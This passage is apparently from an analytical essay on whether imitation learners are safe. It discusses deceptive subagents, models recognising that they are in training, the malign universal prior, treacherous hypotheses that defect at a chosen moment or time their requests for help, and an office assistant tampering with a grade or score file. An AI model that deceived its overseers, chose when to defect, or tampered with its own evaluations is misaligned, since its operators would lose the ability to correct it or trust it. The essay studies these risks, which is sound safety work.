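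So gradient descent removes hesitation, but more and more slowly. It puts no pressure on a mechanism that would hesitate only in situations missing from the training records, such as an invoice dated after the last record. Against such a subagent, Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on the other two pressures. Many training procedures shrink every parameter slightly at each step, and gradient descent pushes back up only the parameters that help with prediction. If each step removed a hundred-thousandth of a parameter's value, an unused parameter would fall to about 1/22,000 of its size in a million steps. That would wear down a subagent that appeared early and didn't help with prediction, but one that appeared shortly before training ended might survive.

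Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. They assume that the subagent has some parameters that the subimitator doesn't use. If a network reuses the same weights for several purposes, the subagent's and subimitator's parameters may overlap, and then the update that keeps the imitation accurate also maintains the subagent.

They still expect the subagent to decay in that case. A network trained to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording will gradually lose the second skill if training continues on pictures alone. Likewise, shared parameters should come to specialise in imitation once a constant "yes" works as well as the subagent. This seems plausible when the skills are that different, but less convincing when the subagent's skill is planning, because the subimitator also needs to plan in order to predict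 people who plan. Only the part that decides when to stop approving would then be unused, and that part could be small.

This hedge applies to transformers, among other architectures. They use the same weights at every position in a text, and when they generate long text they take their own earlier output as input, which amounts to a kind of recurrence.

### What language models know about their own training

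Human text contains a great deal about computers and gradient descent, so a model trained on it can state all three of the subagent's beliefs correctly. According to *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, this removes the simplicity argument against deception in text predictors, because an inner process needs no extra bits to describe the training process if the network already models it to predict text.

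Cohen and Hutter's distinction between Models N and M still partly applies here. The text describes how such systems are trained, but a subagent would also need to connect that description to its own present choice. Predicting text that people wrote earlier does little to teach a network this connection, because the connection improves no prediction. Fine-tuning changes this a little, because developers commonly train assistants on examples in which the assistant introduces itself as an AI model trained by a company. A network that copies those examples learns at least to say that the description applies to the speaker.

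*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi et al., 2026) gives evidence that models can connect what they have read about training with what is happening inside them. Dropout zeroes random parts of a network's internal signals during training, and engineers normally turn it off at deployment. The researchers applied either dropout or random noise to a model's signals while it read one of two sentences, then asked which sentence had been perturbed. When the perturbation was strong enough, all eight models got around 80% or more right, and most got every answer right. Guessing would have got 50% right.

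One model, Olmo 3.1 32B, could be tested at each stage of training. The base version, which had learned only by predicting text, already scored better than chance, and every later version scored above 95%. Imitation alone therefore gave this model some ability to notice a disturbance in its own processing.

Naming the perturbation is closer to what a deceptive subagent would need. Two Qwen models could identify, without any examples, whether the perturbation was "dropout" or "noise", and their accuracy rose with its strength. This also worked with synonyms such as "masking" and "jitter", but with none of 50 unrelated pairs of labels such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". According to their technical documentation, none of the eight models was trained with either perturbation. The two models therefore seem to have done more than recite, since they applied words learned from text to their own current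 state.

Recognising dropout is still far from holding the beliefs in the argument. A model might infer from dropout that it is in training, but not that its outputs will determine how its parameters change. Six of the eight models did poorly at naming the perturbation unaided, although most could learn to do it from labelled examples in the prompt. The two that succeeded were finished models rather than base models, so later training may partly explain their success. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that models could use such signals to behave differently in training and in deployment, but they did not test whether any model does.

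They also quote developers' reports. Anthropic has written that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions", and that most long coding episodes at the start of RL were "grader aware", meaning the model showed awareness of being scored. Awareness present at the start of RL must have come from earlier training. Some of it probably came from imitation, but a lab's earlier training may include more than imitation, so these reports don't show how much.

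### How rare would such a network be?

If training neither reliably produces subagents nor reliably destroys them, the risk depends on how common they are among the networks that training might reach. Many people initially assume that a goal-seeking network must be more complicated than a plain predictor, because it has to represent a goal and plan for it as well as predict the world. If so, a preference for simple networks would be enough to exclude it.

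*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls the idea that one can establish a gap in length between harmless and treacherous predictors "exactly wrong". A network that predicts people already has to represent goals and planning. It might also be possible to make any harmless predictor treacherous by inserting a short piece of code, so that the harmless and treacherous versions would never differ much in length. Preferring fast networks doesn't clearly help either. A treacherous process could wait for the result of a hard calculation, such as recovering a password from its scrambled form, and do a little of the work at a time.

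The essay accepts that treacherous networks may be a small fraction of all possible networks. But training also selects only a tiny fraction, the networks that fit the data very well, and some of these will be treacherous.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* offers a bound on exactly this overlap. It groups possible predictors into bands with about the same loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training has favoured some networks over others, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

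P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and training could raise the share a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The inequality is a theorem, but the paper offers only plausibility arguments that C and R are small.

For R, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the proposed system, the predictor also estimates how much harm each action would do, and a guardrail blocks actions whose estimated harm is too high. A dangerous plan would have to get past the guardrail repeatedly. If a plan needed 50 underestimates of harm, and a faulty predictor made each one independently with probability 1/10, the probability of all 50 would be 10⁻⁵⁰.

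A subagent is a reason to doubt that the errors are independent, because a single rule inside the network, such as "underestimate harm whenever that helps the goal", would produce all 50 at once. R would then depend on how common networks with such a rule are, which is why the essay's short piece of inserted code matters. Bengio and colleagues respond that the pattern is rare whatever produces it, and that consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards it, so the rule would have to arise by accident. This is a good argument that training won't select for a subagent, but it is weaker against a subagent that arises as a by-product of learning something useful, as planning does when a network learns to predict planners.

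The paper's system must state its reasoning in sentences and estimate their probabilities consistently, so an openly scheming explanation should be visible to auditors. The paper concedes that an inner optimiser could still exist in the weights, giving coherent explanations while it steers the answers that matter for safety.

The argument is of limited use for ordinary imitators. The proposed predictor trains on text relabelled as claims that particular people made, which is meant to stop it from adopting their goals, whereas a base model just continues the text. The bound also applies to harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause, but one mistake may be enough to tamper with a reward.

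## Deceptive hypotheses in a Bayesian imitator

Nobody knows how common treacherous networks are among those that training might reach. The question is easier to state for a Bayesian imitator, because its hypotheses and their weights are explicit. Some of those hypotheses may contain goal-seeking processes. The danger depends on how much weight such hypotheses have compared with the hypothesis that correctly describes the demonstrator.

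### Every program as a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, treats every computer program that outputs a sequence as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program n bits long gets a prior weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. These starting weights are called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. As data arrive, the learner discards the programs whose output does not match and predicts the next symbol from the weights of those that remain. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, and a program's length, and so its weight, depends on the programming language.

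Cohen and colleagues suggest a restricted version of this prior for their querying imitator, one that includes only linear-time programs. This makes the imitator computable but still allows elaborate programs, because a linear-time program may do any fixed amount of work before its first output.

### A program with inhabitants

In a 2016 post, Paul Christiano argued that programs containing intelligent beings may account for much of the universal prior's weight, and that these beings would have reason to deceive whoever uses the prior.

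1. A very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws. Christiano expects that a Turing machine (a minimal abstract computer) with only two to four internal states could probably do it.
2. Intelligent life is likely to appear in some of these universes. Its scientists may eventually work out that their world is a simple program, and that people elsewhere might be weighing simple programs to make predictions.
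3. Some of these beings decide to influence those predictions. They pick at random a stream of data that someone uses for important decisions, and rearrange their own world so that the program outputs that stream.
4. Nearly all such attempts fail to match the data, and the learner discards them. The few that match gain weight along with every other accurate hypothesis.
5. At an important moment, the beings output a wrong prediction, chosen for its effect on the learner's world.

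For the office assistant, the stream would be the clerk's decisions. The assistant would act on its predictions, so a wrong one could, for example, lead it to overwrite the manager's file of grades.

Christiano measures how unlikely a behaviour is in bits. If only one civilisation in a thousand would try this, specifying one that does takes about ten more bits, which is few if describing Earth takes hundreds. He thought it plausible that such civilisations start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. Cohen and Hutter note that he considers the argument possibly, but not probably, correct for the AI systems people will actually build. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at greater length, with examples.

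### Three explanations of the clerk's records

Cohen and Hutter accept that the hypothesis about the beings is coherent but argue that it would have little weight. They compare three explanations of the same records.

- The plain account describes how Earth works and then where on Earth the records come from.
- The direct sample defines an "important and exploitable" world, meaning one where a well-timed wrong prediction could do a great deal. It then says which of those worlds is Earth, and where the records are.
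- The broadcast describes beings who sample from the important and exploitable worlds and output what they find. It must also say which world they happened to pick, and where in it.

The direct sample is harmless because it contains nobody who could choose to output a wrong prediction. If the direct sample is much shorter than the broadcast, it gets nearly all the weight. Cohen and Hutter give no bit counts, but invented numbers show how the comparison works.

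| Part of the description | Plain account | Direct sample | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of Earth's universe | 300 | – | – |
| Definition of an important world | – | 150 | – |
| A simple universe with intelligent beings | – | – | 40 |
| Their decision to broadcast | – | – | 10 |
| Getting the broadcast to the program's output | – | – | r |
| Which important world is Earth | – | 50 | 50 |
| Where on Earth the records are | 500 | 500 | 500 |
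| Total | 800 | 700 | 600 + r |

The broadcast is shorter than the direct sample if r is below 100. At r = 40, it has 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) times the weight of the direct sample. The broadcast saves bits because the beings work out which worlds are important, so the program doesn't have to define importance.

Cohen and Hutter think that this saving is an illusion. They argue that intelligence alone does not lead anyone to broadcast other worlds' data, so the description must also specify beings who don't mind that the scheme uses resources, is futile, and can't be checked for success. They also reject Christiano's early claim that the number of bits needed to specify a location leaves room for a shorter hypothesis. The beings have to hit on the same location by luck, so the 500 bits count towards the length of every hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy sided with Christiano on this in the comments on *Formal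 Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. She wrote that a simulation hypothesis can explain why the AI is at a point suitable for such an attack, which shortens the description of where its data come from.

She proposed changing the prior. It would still favour short descriptions of physical laws, but it would favour ease of computation for the rules that read data out of the world. The beings would then gain nothing by shortening those rules. Christiano was wary, because the beings could exploit any remaining difference between this prior and the right one. Kosoy thought many such differences would be harmless, since beings from universes that fit a bias in the prior would tend to share the bias and choose the wrong targets.

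Cohen and Hutter add that if the broadcast were the simplest explanation, people should believe it about their own lives and conclude that something like Descartes's demon had staged everything they ever saw. Christiano had already answered a similar argument from Kosoy by saying that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer probably does some work to decide which parts of reality matter, but that this is no reason to think reality works that way. His answer seems right for a learner whose prior is a poor guide to the world, but anyone who thinks the universal prior is the correct standard of belief cannot use it.

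### Can the beings reach the output?

Cohen had disputed r itself in 2021, in his *Response to What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like*. A program's output rule reads its internal workings but has no effect on them, so the inhabitants of the simulated world can't learn the rule from anything that happens inside it. Cohen's example is a machine whose output depends on which of 80 situations it is in. In each situation, the rule can write 0, 1 or nothing, so there are 3⁸⁰ possible rules, about 10³⁸. Even if the inhabitants know everything else about the machine, a guess at the rule has only a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of being right, which is equivalent to about 127 bits. With r at 127, the broadcast in the table is 27 bits longer than the direct sample and has less than a hundred-millionth of its weight.

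Cohen also doubted that sensible beings would guess. Someone offered a certain 0.9 or an even chance of 0 or 1 does not toss a coin and then act as if the gamble were certain to return 1. In his view, each step of the story replaces reasonable goal-directed behaviour with a random choice, at a penalty of a few bits, until the beings' intelligence explains almost nothing. He added that beings who believed their world would keep running only while its output matched someone's data would mostly want to keep the match going, and a deliberate error would end the match.

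Christiano replied with a more detailed story about a civilisation that discovers its physics is a 22-state Turing machine. It spends a tiny share of its resources on many possible channels at once, perhaps by staging collisions of unprecedented energy, arranging star-sized clumps of matter or building a quadrillion cameras, and never learns whether any of this worked.

He argued that the 3⁸⁰ figure compares the wrong things, because none of those small rules would read the data from one particular camera on Earth either. A program that reads the camera needs many extra states, and most ways of adding states produce garbage. Among those that produce something coherent, he expected far more to read a signal that a civilisation had built to be found than to read one ordinary camera. He challenged Cohen to name a rule that reads a camera and is so simple that he himself could not describe a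 simpler rule that reads something the beings control.

This answer defends the broadcast well against the plain account, which also has to locate a camera. It is weaker against the direct sample, which involves no beings. Against the direct sample, Christiano could say only that he found it implausible that "a data stream someone would want to manipulate" is simpler to specify directly than through the beings. The disagreement is therefore about which of two programs is shorter, and nobody knows how to measure their lengths. In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter write that Christiano had seemed to accept their point about location, but that later conversations had not made his view clear.

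The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program cannot calculate it or simulate anyone who does. This objection may matter less in practice, because any real learner would use an approximation, which the beings might be able to compute. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) still had many reservations but came to take the argument more seriously, because a Solomonoff learner does not expect to be running on a computer and an attacker might exploit that. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the conclusion does not depend on Solomonoff induction. If he is right, choosing a different prior may not remove the problem.

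### Two imitators face the same turn

Cohen's *Formal Solution* post presented the querying imitator as a defence that works even if deceptive hypotheses have substantial weight. The inner alignment problem in its title is that of ensuring that a trained system pursues only the goal its training was meant to instil. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term, first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after another commenter explained that Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can still select a treacherous model.

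Suppose only two hypotheses about the clerk remain, the clerk's true policy and a broadcast that has given exactly the same probabilities as that policy on every record. Since both fit the records equally well, their relative weights are the same as in the prior, however many records there are. Then a letter arrives for which the true policy gives probability 0.7 to telephoning and 0.3 to paying, while the broadcast gives probability 1 to overwriting the file of grades.

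A plain Bayesian mixture averages its hypotheses, so it overwrites the file with a probability equal to the broadcast hypothesis's posterior weight. For the querying imitator, the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to each of the three actions is 0, so it always asks the clerk. The clerk telephones, and the broadcast hypothesis loses all its weight because it gave telephoning a probability of 0.

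The result depends on the two programs' lengths. The last column assumes that α is one in a million, where α sets how small a model's weight can be for the model to stay in the top set.

| Broadcast compared with true policy | Plain mixture overwrites the file | Querying imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | About once in a million | Ignores the broadcast |
| 5 bits longer | 3% | Asks the clerk |
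| Same length | 50% | Asks the clerk |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | Asks the clerk |
| 20 bits shorter | Almost certainly | Overwrites the file |

The two imitators differ most when the deceptive hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than the true one. The plain mixture is almost certain to tamper, and would learn nothing from it because nobody shows it what the clerk would have done. The querying imitator discards the broadcast hypothesis after one query.

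A subtler broadcast might give telephoning a probability of 0.69 and paying 0.31. The imitator would then query 1% of the time and pay with probability 0.303 instead of 0.3. So as long as the true policy is in the top set, the beings can distort the imitator's behaviour only slightly.

In the last row, the true policy has less than a millionth of the weight and drops out of the top set, leaving only the broadcast. An α of one in a million protects against a broadcast up to 19 bits shorter than the true policy, and α must be halved for each further bit. With the invented lengths from earlier and r = 40, the best accurate hypothesis is 60 bits longer than the broadcast, so α would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁸.

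### How many questions?

A single treacherous model uses up only one query, however much more weight it has than the true policy. But Christiano pointed out that one short treacherous program implies many. If it is k bits shorter than the true policy, there are 2ᵏ ways to add k bits of padding, and each padded version is no longer than the true policy. Each version could turn treacherous at a different letter, as in his earlier example where every query removes just one wrong model.

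A k of 10 means about a thousand queries. A k of 20 means about a million, which would take 42 years for an office that handles 25,000 letters a year. Christiano would not have been surprised by a k of 100 in models a trillion bits long, and a k that large would mean about 10³⁰ queries.

Cohen's best guess was that k is negative, meaning that the true policy is the shorter program. A treacherous model has to work out what the clerk would do and also decide when to turn, so the part that predicts the clerk should be simpler by itself. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. People are compressible, so the shortest program that produces a clerk's behaviour may work this way. Cohen would have to show that whatever reasoning compresses the clerk inside the treacherous model also works outside it. Christiano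 said this was the hard part, and that if Cohen could show it, nobody would need a querying imitator, because the simplest model would be safe. Cohen agreed that this was his main view and said he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would turn. Cohen expected many to choose the same few important moments, so that one query would eliminate a large group. If the models spread out, they would use up the clerk's patience, but any model that turned early would be eliminated without gaining anything. Christiano answered that competent models would avoid the crowded moments. He argued that if the firm is willing to answer a billion queries and faces a billion competent models, it should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity would allow.

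Cohen responded that the imitator asks whenever a model in the top set disagrees, rather than saving a fixed number of queries for the times when a model is most likely to turn. A model that turns while the truth is also in the top set therefore always triggers a query. Its best strategy is to keep imitating the clerk in case the operators raise α. Christiano's conclusion seems to depend on the imitator sometimes failing to ask, which the minimum rule prevents while the truth is in the top set. But the number of queries is no lower if the models turn anyway, through error or because their goals lead them to gamble.

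### If the truth drops out

Hubinger described a more patient strategy, in which treacherous models copy the true policy perfectly until the imitator stops consulting it, then all defect at once. Cohen replied that copying cannot make the imitator drop the true policy, since a perfect copy gains no weight relative to the original. If α is low enough, the imitator never stops consulting the true policy. If α is too high, the true policy is excluded from the start or soon dropped through bad luck, so waiting is hardly necessary.

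Koen Holtman imagined a case in which α was set too large and the true model of the demonstrator was excluded. The demonstrator works alone and keeps a hammer ready to smash the machine if it misbehaves. Every treacherous model predicts that the machine must behave until he is distracted, so they all imitate him perfectly until then and then all predict the action that kills him. After his death their predictions differ, so the imitator asks for help. Nobody answers, and the learner records each silence as the demonstrator's choice to do nothing. The models that predicted anything else lose their weight, and the imitator ends up doing nothing. Its policy now matches its data, which look as if the demonstrator had intended to be killed.

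Demonstrators who remain in charge face another problem, which *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* treats as the most serious objection to requiring agreement among models. A treacherous model cannot determine the imitator's action, but by disagreeing with the other models it can control when the imitator asks for help. The essay gives the example of a self-driving car that asks for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. In the office, a question could arrive a minute before a payment deadline, or at the end of a long day when the clerk approves whatever is on the screen. Cohen and colleagues' bounds on whole courses of events do not cover this problem because they require fairness, which fails if being asked changes how the clerk responds.

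Keeping the system in a safe setting until its models have settled would not help, because a short program can imitate the clerk for an extraordinarily long time before it starts to behave differently. According to the essay, for programs up to a given length, the best general bound on the time the models take to settle is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

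## Imitators in situations their demonstrators never faced

An imitator can also go wrong without any treacherous program inside it. Suppose the office assistant mistakenly pays an invoice twice. The clerk never did this, so the year of records contains no letter from a supplier asking what to do with the extra money. The assistant has little to guide its reply, and if it replies badly, the next letter will be even less like those in the records.

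### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the shortfall of a cloned policy can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound. Let T be the number of steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let e be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. Then

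cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T² × e.

For a task of 100 letters and an e of 0.001, the bound allows 10 wrong letters, although 100 × 0.001 is only 0.1. The bound is higher because e counts errors only in situations that the clerk reaches. Suppose that one mistake puts the assistant in situations the clerk never reaches, where it gets every later letter wrong. If the first mistake is equally likely at each letter, the expected number of wrong letters is about 4.9. If the assistant instead has a 10% chance of getting the opening letter wrong and otherwise gets every letter right, e is still 0.001, but the expected number is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

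Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The imitator first trains on records of the clerk's work. Then, over many rounds, the imitator does the work, the clerk writes down what they would have done with each letter, and the imitator trains on everything collected so far. Now let e be the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the clerk handles everything afterwards. The extra cost is then at most u × T × e. With u at 1, that is 0.1 in the example, a hundredth of the earlier bound.

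The bound depends heavily on u, which is small if the clerk can correct a mistake within a few steps, as when a supplier returns a double payment. If the assistant wires the money to a fraudster, the damage may last for the rest of the task, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again T² × e. Tampering with the manager's file may well cause similarly lasting damage, especially if the change affects who checks the assistant's work. DAgger also lets the imitator act before it collects the clerk's answer, whereas the querying imitator of Cohen and colleagues hands over the decision before acting.

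DAgger finishes by returning the version with the lowest error in the situations that version led to. The clerk would be easy to predict for a version that provoked only routine letters, so this comparison could favour steering. Ross and colleagues note that the same guarantee holds for a version picked at random, so developers could do that instead without losing the guarantee.

### What later theory changes

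Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the square is often avoidable without calling the demonstrator back. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss that language models use. They assumed realizability and a deterministic demonstrator, who always does the same thing in the same situation. Their lemmas imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

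P(the imitator ever departs from the demonstrator during a task) ≤ 8 × ln(2N/δ) ÷ n,

where N is the number of policies the learner considers and n is the number of recorded tasks. The length of the task does not appear. With a million policies, a δ of 1% and 1,500 recorded tasks, the limit is about 10%, whether a task has ten letters or a thousand.

A departure can at worst spoil the whole task, so the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T, not T². This is consistent with the 10 wrong letters above, where the assistant departed from the clerk in 10% of tasks. The new result is that longer tasks need not make a departure more likely, because a longer task also supplies more records of the same rule. This requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. If it learned a separate rule for each step, N would grow with the length of the task, and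 the expected number of mistakes would again grow in proportion to T².

Foster and colleagues checked the prediction by cloning RL-trained policies for a simulated walking body and an Atari game. Relative to the policies they copied, the clones did no worse as the tasks got longer. In small language-generation experiments, performance was also largely independent of length, though the results were more mixed.

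But people are not deterministic, and the clerk telephones only seven times in ten. For demonstrators who act at random, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of recorded tasks needed can again grow with the square of the task length in the worst case. Even a 10% limit on the chance of any departure is not very reassuring when a single departure could be an edit to the grade file.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, like the forces in a robot's joints. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system that the policy controls is stable, because of feedback between that system and an imperfect copy of the expert. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, a hundred steps would multiply it by 131. The paper also finds that demonstrations prevent this if they cover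 a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, collecting exploratory demonstrations and having the policy commit to several actions at a time. It describes compounding errors as less harmful when actions are discrete, as they are for an office assistant that picks words and buttons.

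All the encouraging results for discrete actions assume that the learner could in principle copy the demonstrator. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, consider learners that can't, for example because a robot's sensors or limbs differ from a person's. In the office, a colleague may tell the clerk that a supplier is going bankrupt, information that the software never receives. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and they argue that it has to interact with the environment during training.

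Bringing back the demonstrator or letting the learner act in the environment reduces compounding error, but it weakens the argument about reward. The learner could then influence its training data, which it can't do when the records are already finished.

### Plans without human limits

An imitator could handle every familiar kind of letter perfectly and still meet one unlike any on record. Suppose the firm changes its software so that the assistant can edit the manager's grade file, which the clerk never could. The clerk would presumably have responded to that access in a particular way, but many rules that fit the records equally well predict different responses. Another year of ordinary letters would do little to narrow them down.

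In *imitation learning considered unsafe* (2019), David Krueger, the first author of the experiments on hidden incentives, reasons that people's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something like human planning. But it is unlikely to learn exactly the human process. A person may plan over a limited period, or care only up to a point about any one goal, and the model may learn the planning without these limits. It would then pursue the person's goals more relentlessly than the person does, and might seek power as a means to them. Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would".

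Suppose a Bayesian imitator needs 10 bits to describe the clerk's limits. It then starts by giving a planner without those limits 1,024 times as much weight as a planner with them. Each record of a choice that the unlimited planner would be half as likely to make as the limited one halves this ratio, so ten such records make the weights equal. Records of choices that both planners would be equally likely to make, such as paying an ordinary invoice on time, don't change the ratio.

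Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to model all the data, and that it would be "curiously cumbersome" to hold that people act like people in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones. Only a dataset made up entirely of optimal actions would avoid this difficulty, and nobody could assemble one because people can't recognise optimal actions. They add that no person has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to be sure of success. Even very thorough human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, doesn't resemble that, and a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human thoroughness from optimal behaviour.

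This is a strong reply to the fear of an all-out optimiser, but a much smaller modelling error is enough to cause tampering. In the earlier example, a planner who cares only about the grades prefers reprogramming the manager's keyboard to ordinary work if γ is above about 0.92. If the clerk is such a planner with a γ of 0.9, the clerk leaves the keyboard alone because the gain in grades is too far off. A model of the clerk with a γ of 0.95 would reprogram it. Both values describe someone who looks a few weeks ahead, and a year of routine letters might not be enough to tell them apart.

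If the clerk leaves the keyboard alone out of honesty, the model has to learn that honesty, and records of days without temptation provide little evidence of it. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced learner will probably make a small change to a wrong explanation if doing so produces a better one. This argument holds only if some record favours the better explanation.

Krueger was undecided about his own argument. One objection was that a Bayesian predictor would immediately discard any hypothesis on which the human plans well enough to take over the world, because the human in the records never does. He called this a very good argument, but said he had in mind something closer to a deep neural network. Such a network might suddenly learn that people plan, and only later learn that they plan within limits and by rules of thumb. It would be dangerous in the interval between the two. If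 an imitator is trained on finished records, that interval should fall within training, when nobody acts on its outputs. The interval matters more for imitators that keep learning while in use, and for those whose records never show the limits of human planning.

A commenter on Krueger's post argued that if a human could take over an AI laboratory by force and never does, even a simple classifier could distinguish an imitator reaching for weapons from that human. The commenter thought ruling out subtler ways of taking control would need a further argument, perhaps that a classifier able to inspect the imitator's internal states would detect the plan. Krueger doubted that developers would have imitators that good in the coming decades.

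### Continuing a story about an AI

Cohen and Hutter doubt that a human-written story could contain a working plan for conquest. They also dispute the start of Branwen's scenario, in which a text predictor mistakes its own recent output for the opening of a story about a dangerous AI. They argue that the records come from people on Earth, so a predictor has no reason to prefer the hypothesis that its text comes from inside a story about a superintelligence. They think this could happen only if someone started such a story on purpose, as with ChaosGPT, a 2023 project in which a user gave a language-model agent goals such as destroying humanity.

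That defence is weaker for chat assistants. Developers often tell the model at the start of a conversation that it is an AI system, which is true. But until recently almost everything in the training text came from people, so a model working out how an AI system would continue has to rely partly on what people have written *about* AI. That includes technical manuals and news reports, but also a lot of fiction in which the machine turns on its makers.

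Suppose an assistant has just received write access to its own score file. Given the text so far, it puts 20% weight on continuing as fiction in which the AI edits the file half the time, and 80% on continuing as an office log in which such edits happen one time in a thousand. It then edits the file with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 10%. If the conversation had opened with an invoice number and no mention of AI, the weight on fiction might be 0.1%, and the probability of an edit would fall to about 0.15%.

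On this account, developers could reduce the risk by removing such stories from the training text or by adding accounts of AI systems that leave the file alone. Fine-tuning on examples of a well-behaved assistant should also help, since it replaces guesses about AI characters with direct demonstrations. The numbers above are invented, and measuring the real effect would require comparing models trained identically except for text about misbehaving AI. The comparison would need to test what the models do with a file, because a model that describes itself as a villain when a user asks about its plans may or may not act like one.

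### People who have never had power

One commenter agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but not with their argument for it, objecting that people have lacked the ability to take total control, not necessarily the will. The commenter thought some people would certainly use such power to subjugate everyone else.

Another participant in the discussion defended the argument by appealing to ordinary human wants. Extra money matters less the more one has, so a person who receives $10 million would rather invest it safely than gamble on reaching $10 trillion. The participant added that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would be wary of gaining it suddenly. Many imitators would also exist at the same time, which would limit what any one of them could do.

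The critic accepted that imitators would probably share people's declining appetite for resources, and so would avoid very large risks. But this does not stop someone from taking power when the risk is small. The critic would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted to take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, assuming they could keep and spend it. The defender thought very few would. Both estimates are guesses, which somewhat supports the critic's original point.

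The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. The claim that very few people with total control would accept extinction is also a prediction about a situation nobody has been in. But people's attachment to family and friends gives it some support, and the critic was also "pretty confident" of it.

Tampering raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Demonstrations from a clerk who never had access to the grade file don't show whether the clerk would leave it alone. These missing data are easy to get, though, because plenty of people can alter files that affect their own pay, and developers could include their conduct among the demonstrations. Developers can't do the same for taking over the world, because no comparable group of people has had the chance.

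The critic, who doubted that copying people would produce godlike abilities, thought imitators were probably safe for that different reason, which applies only while the imitator stays weak.

### Can a copy outperform the people it copies?

An early test of this limit used chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on transcripts of human games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and learned to predict the next character of the transcript without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model that failed five times in a row to produce a legal move lost the game.

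Performance depended on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks moves with the probabilities it learned. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always picks the move with the highest probability. At 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass that rating.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, an imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best demonstrator. A perfect imitator's average score is the average of the demonstrators' scores, which cannot exceed the best of them. An imitator sampled at a low temperature can do better because low temperature acts like a majority vote. Suppose a clerk handles a type of letter correctly 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of several different mistakes. A perfect imitator is also right 60% of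 the time, but one that always takes the clerk's most frequent action is right every time.

The chess results fit this explanation. The lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points over ordinary sampling, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed to improve because stronger players vary less, leaving fewer individual errors to average away. They found less variety among the moves in that dataset, but could measure it only in positions that occurred many times.

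They stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. That seems right for this mechanism, since a majority vote cannot select a move that nobody makes. An imitator could still become more consistent than anyone it learned from.

A low temperature can make an imitator tamper less or more often than its demonstrators did. In the earlier example of a clerk who changed the manager's file on 4 of 250 days, an imitator that always took the most likely action would normally never change it. But if 60% of clerks round up their hours when nobody checks, the imitator would round them up every time. The argument that an imitator has no reward to seize assumed that it takes each action as often as its demonstrators would, which is no longer true. The conclusion about incentives still holds, because lowering the temperature doesn't introduce a reward,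 but the demonstrators' rate of cheating is no longer a reliable estimate of the imitator's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued more generally that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. A clerk needs no skill to read a four-digit code off a phone and type it into a form, but a predictor that can only guess gives the right code a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a loss of about 9.2. Training favours any ability that would reduce this loss, including abilities the clerk lacks. So a network trained to predict human records might learn skills beyond those of the people who made them.

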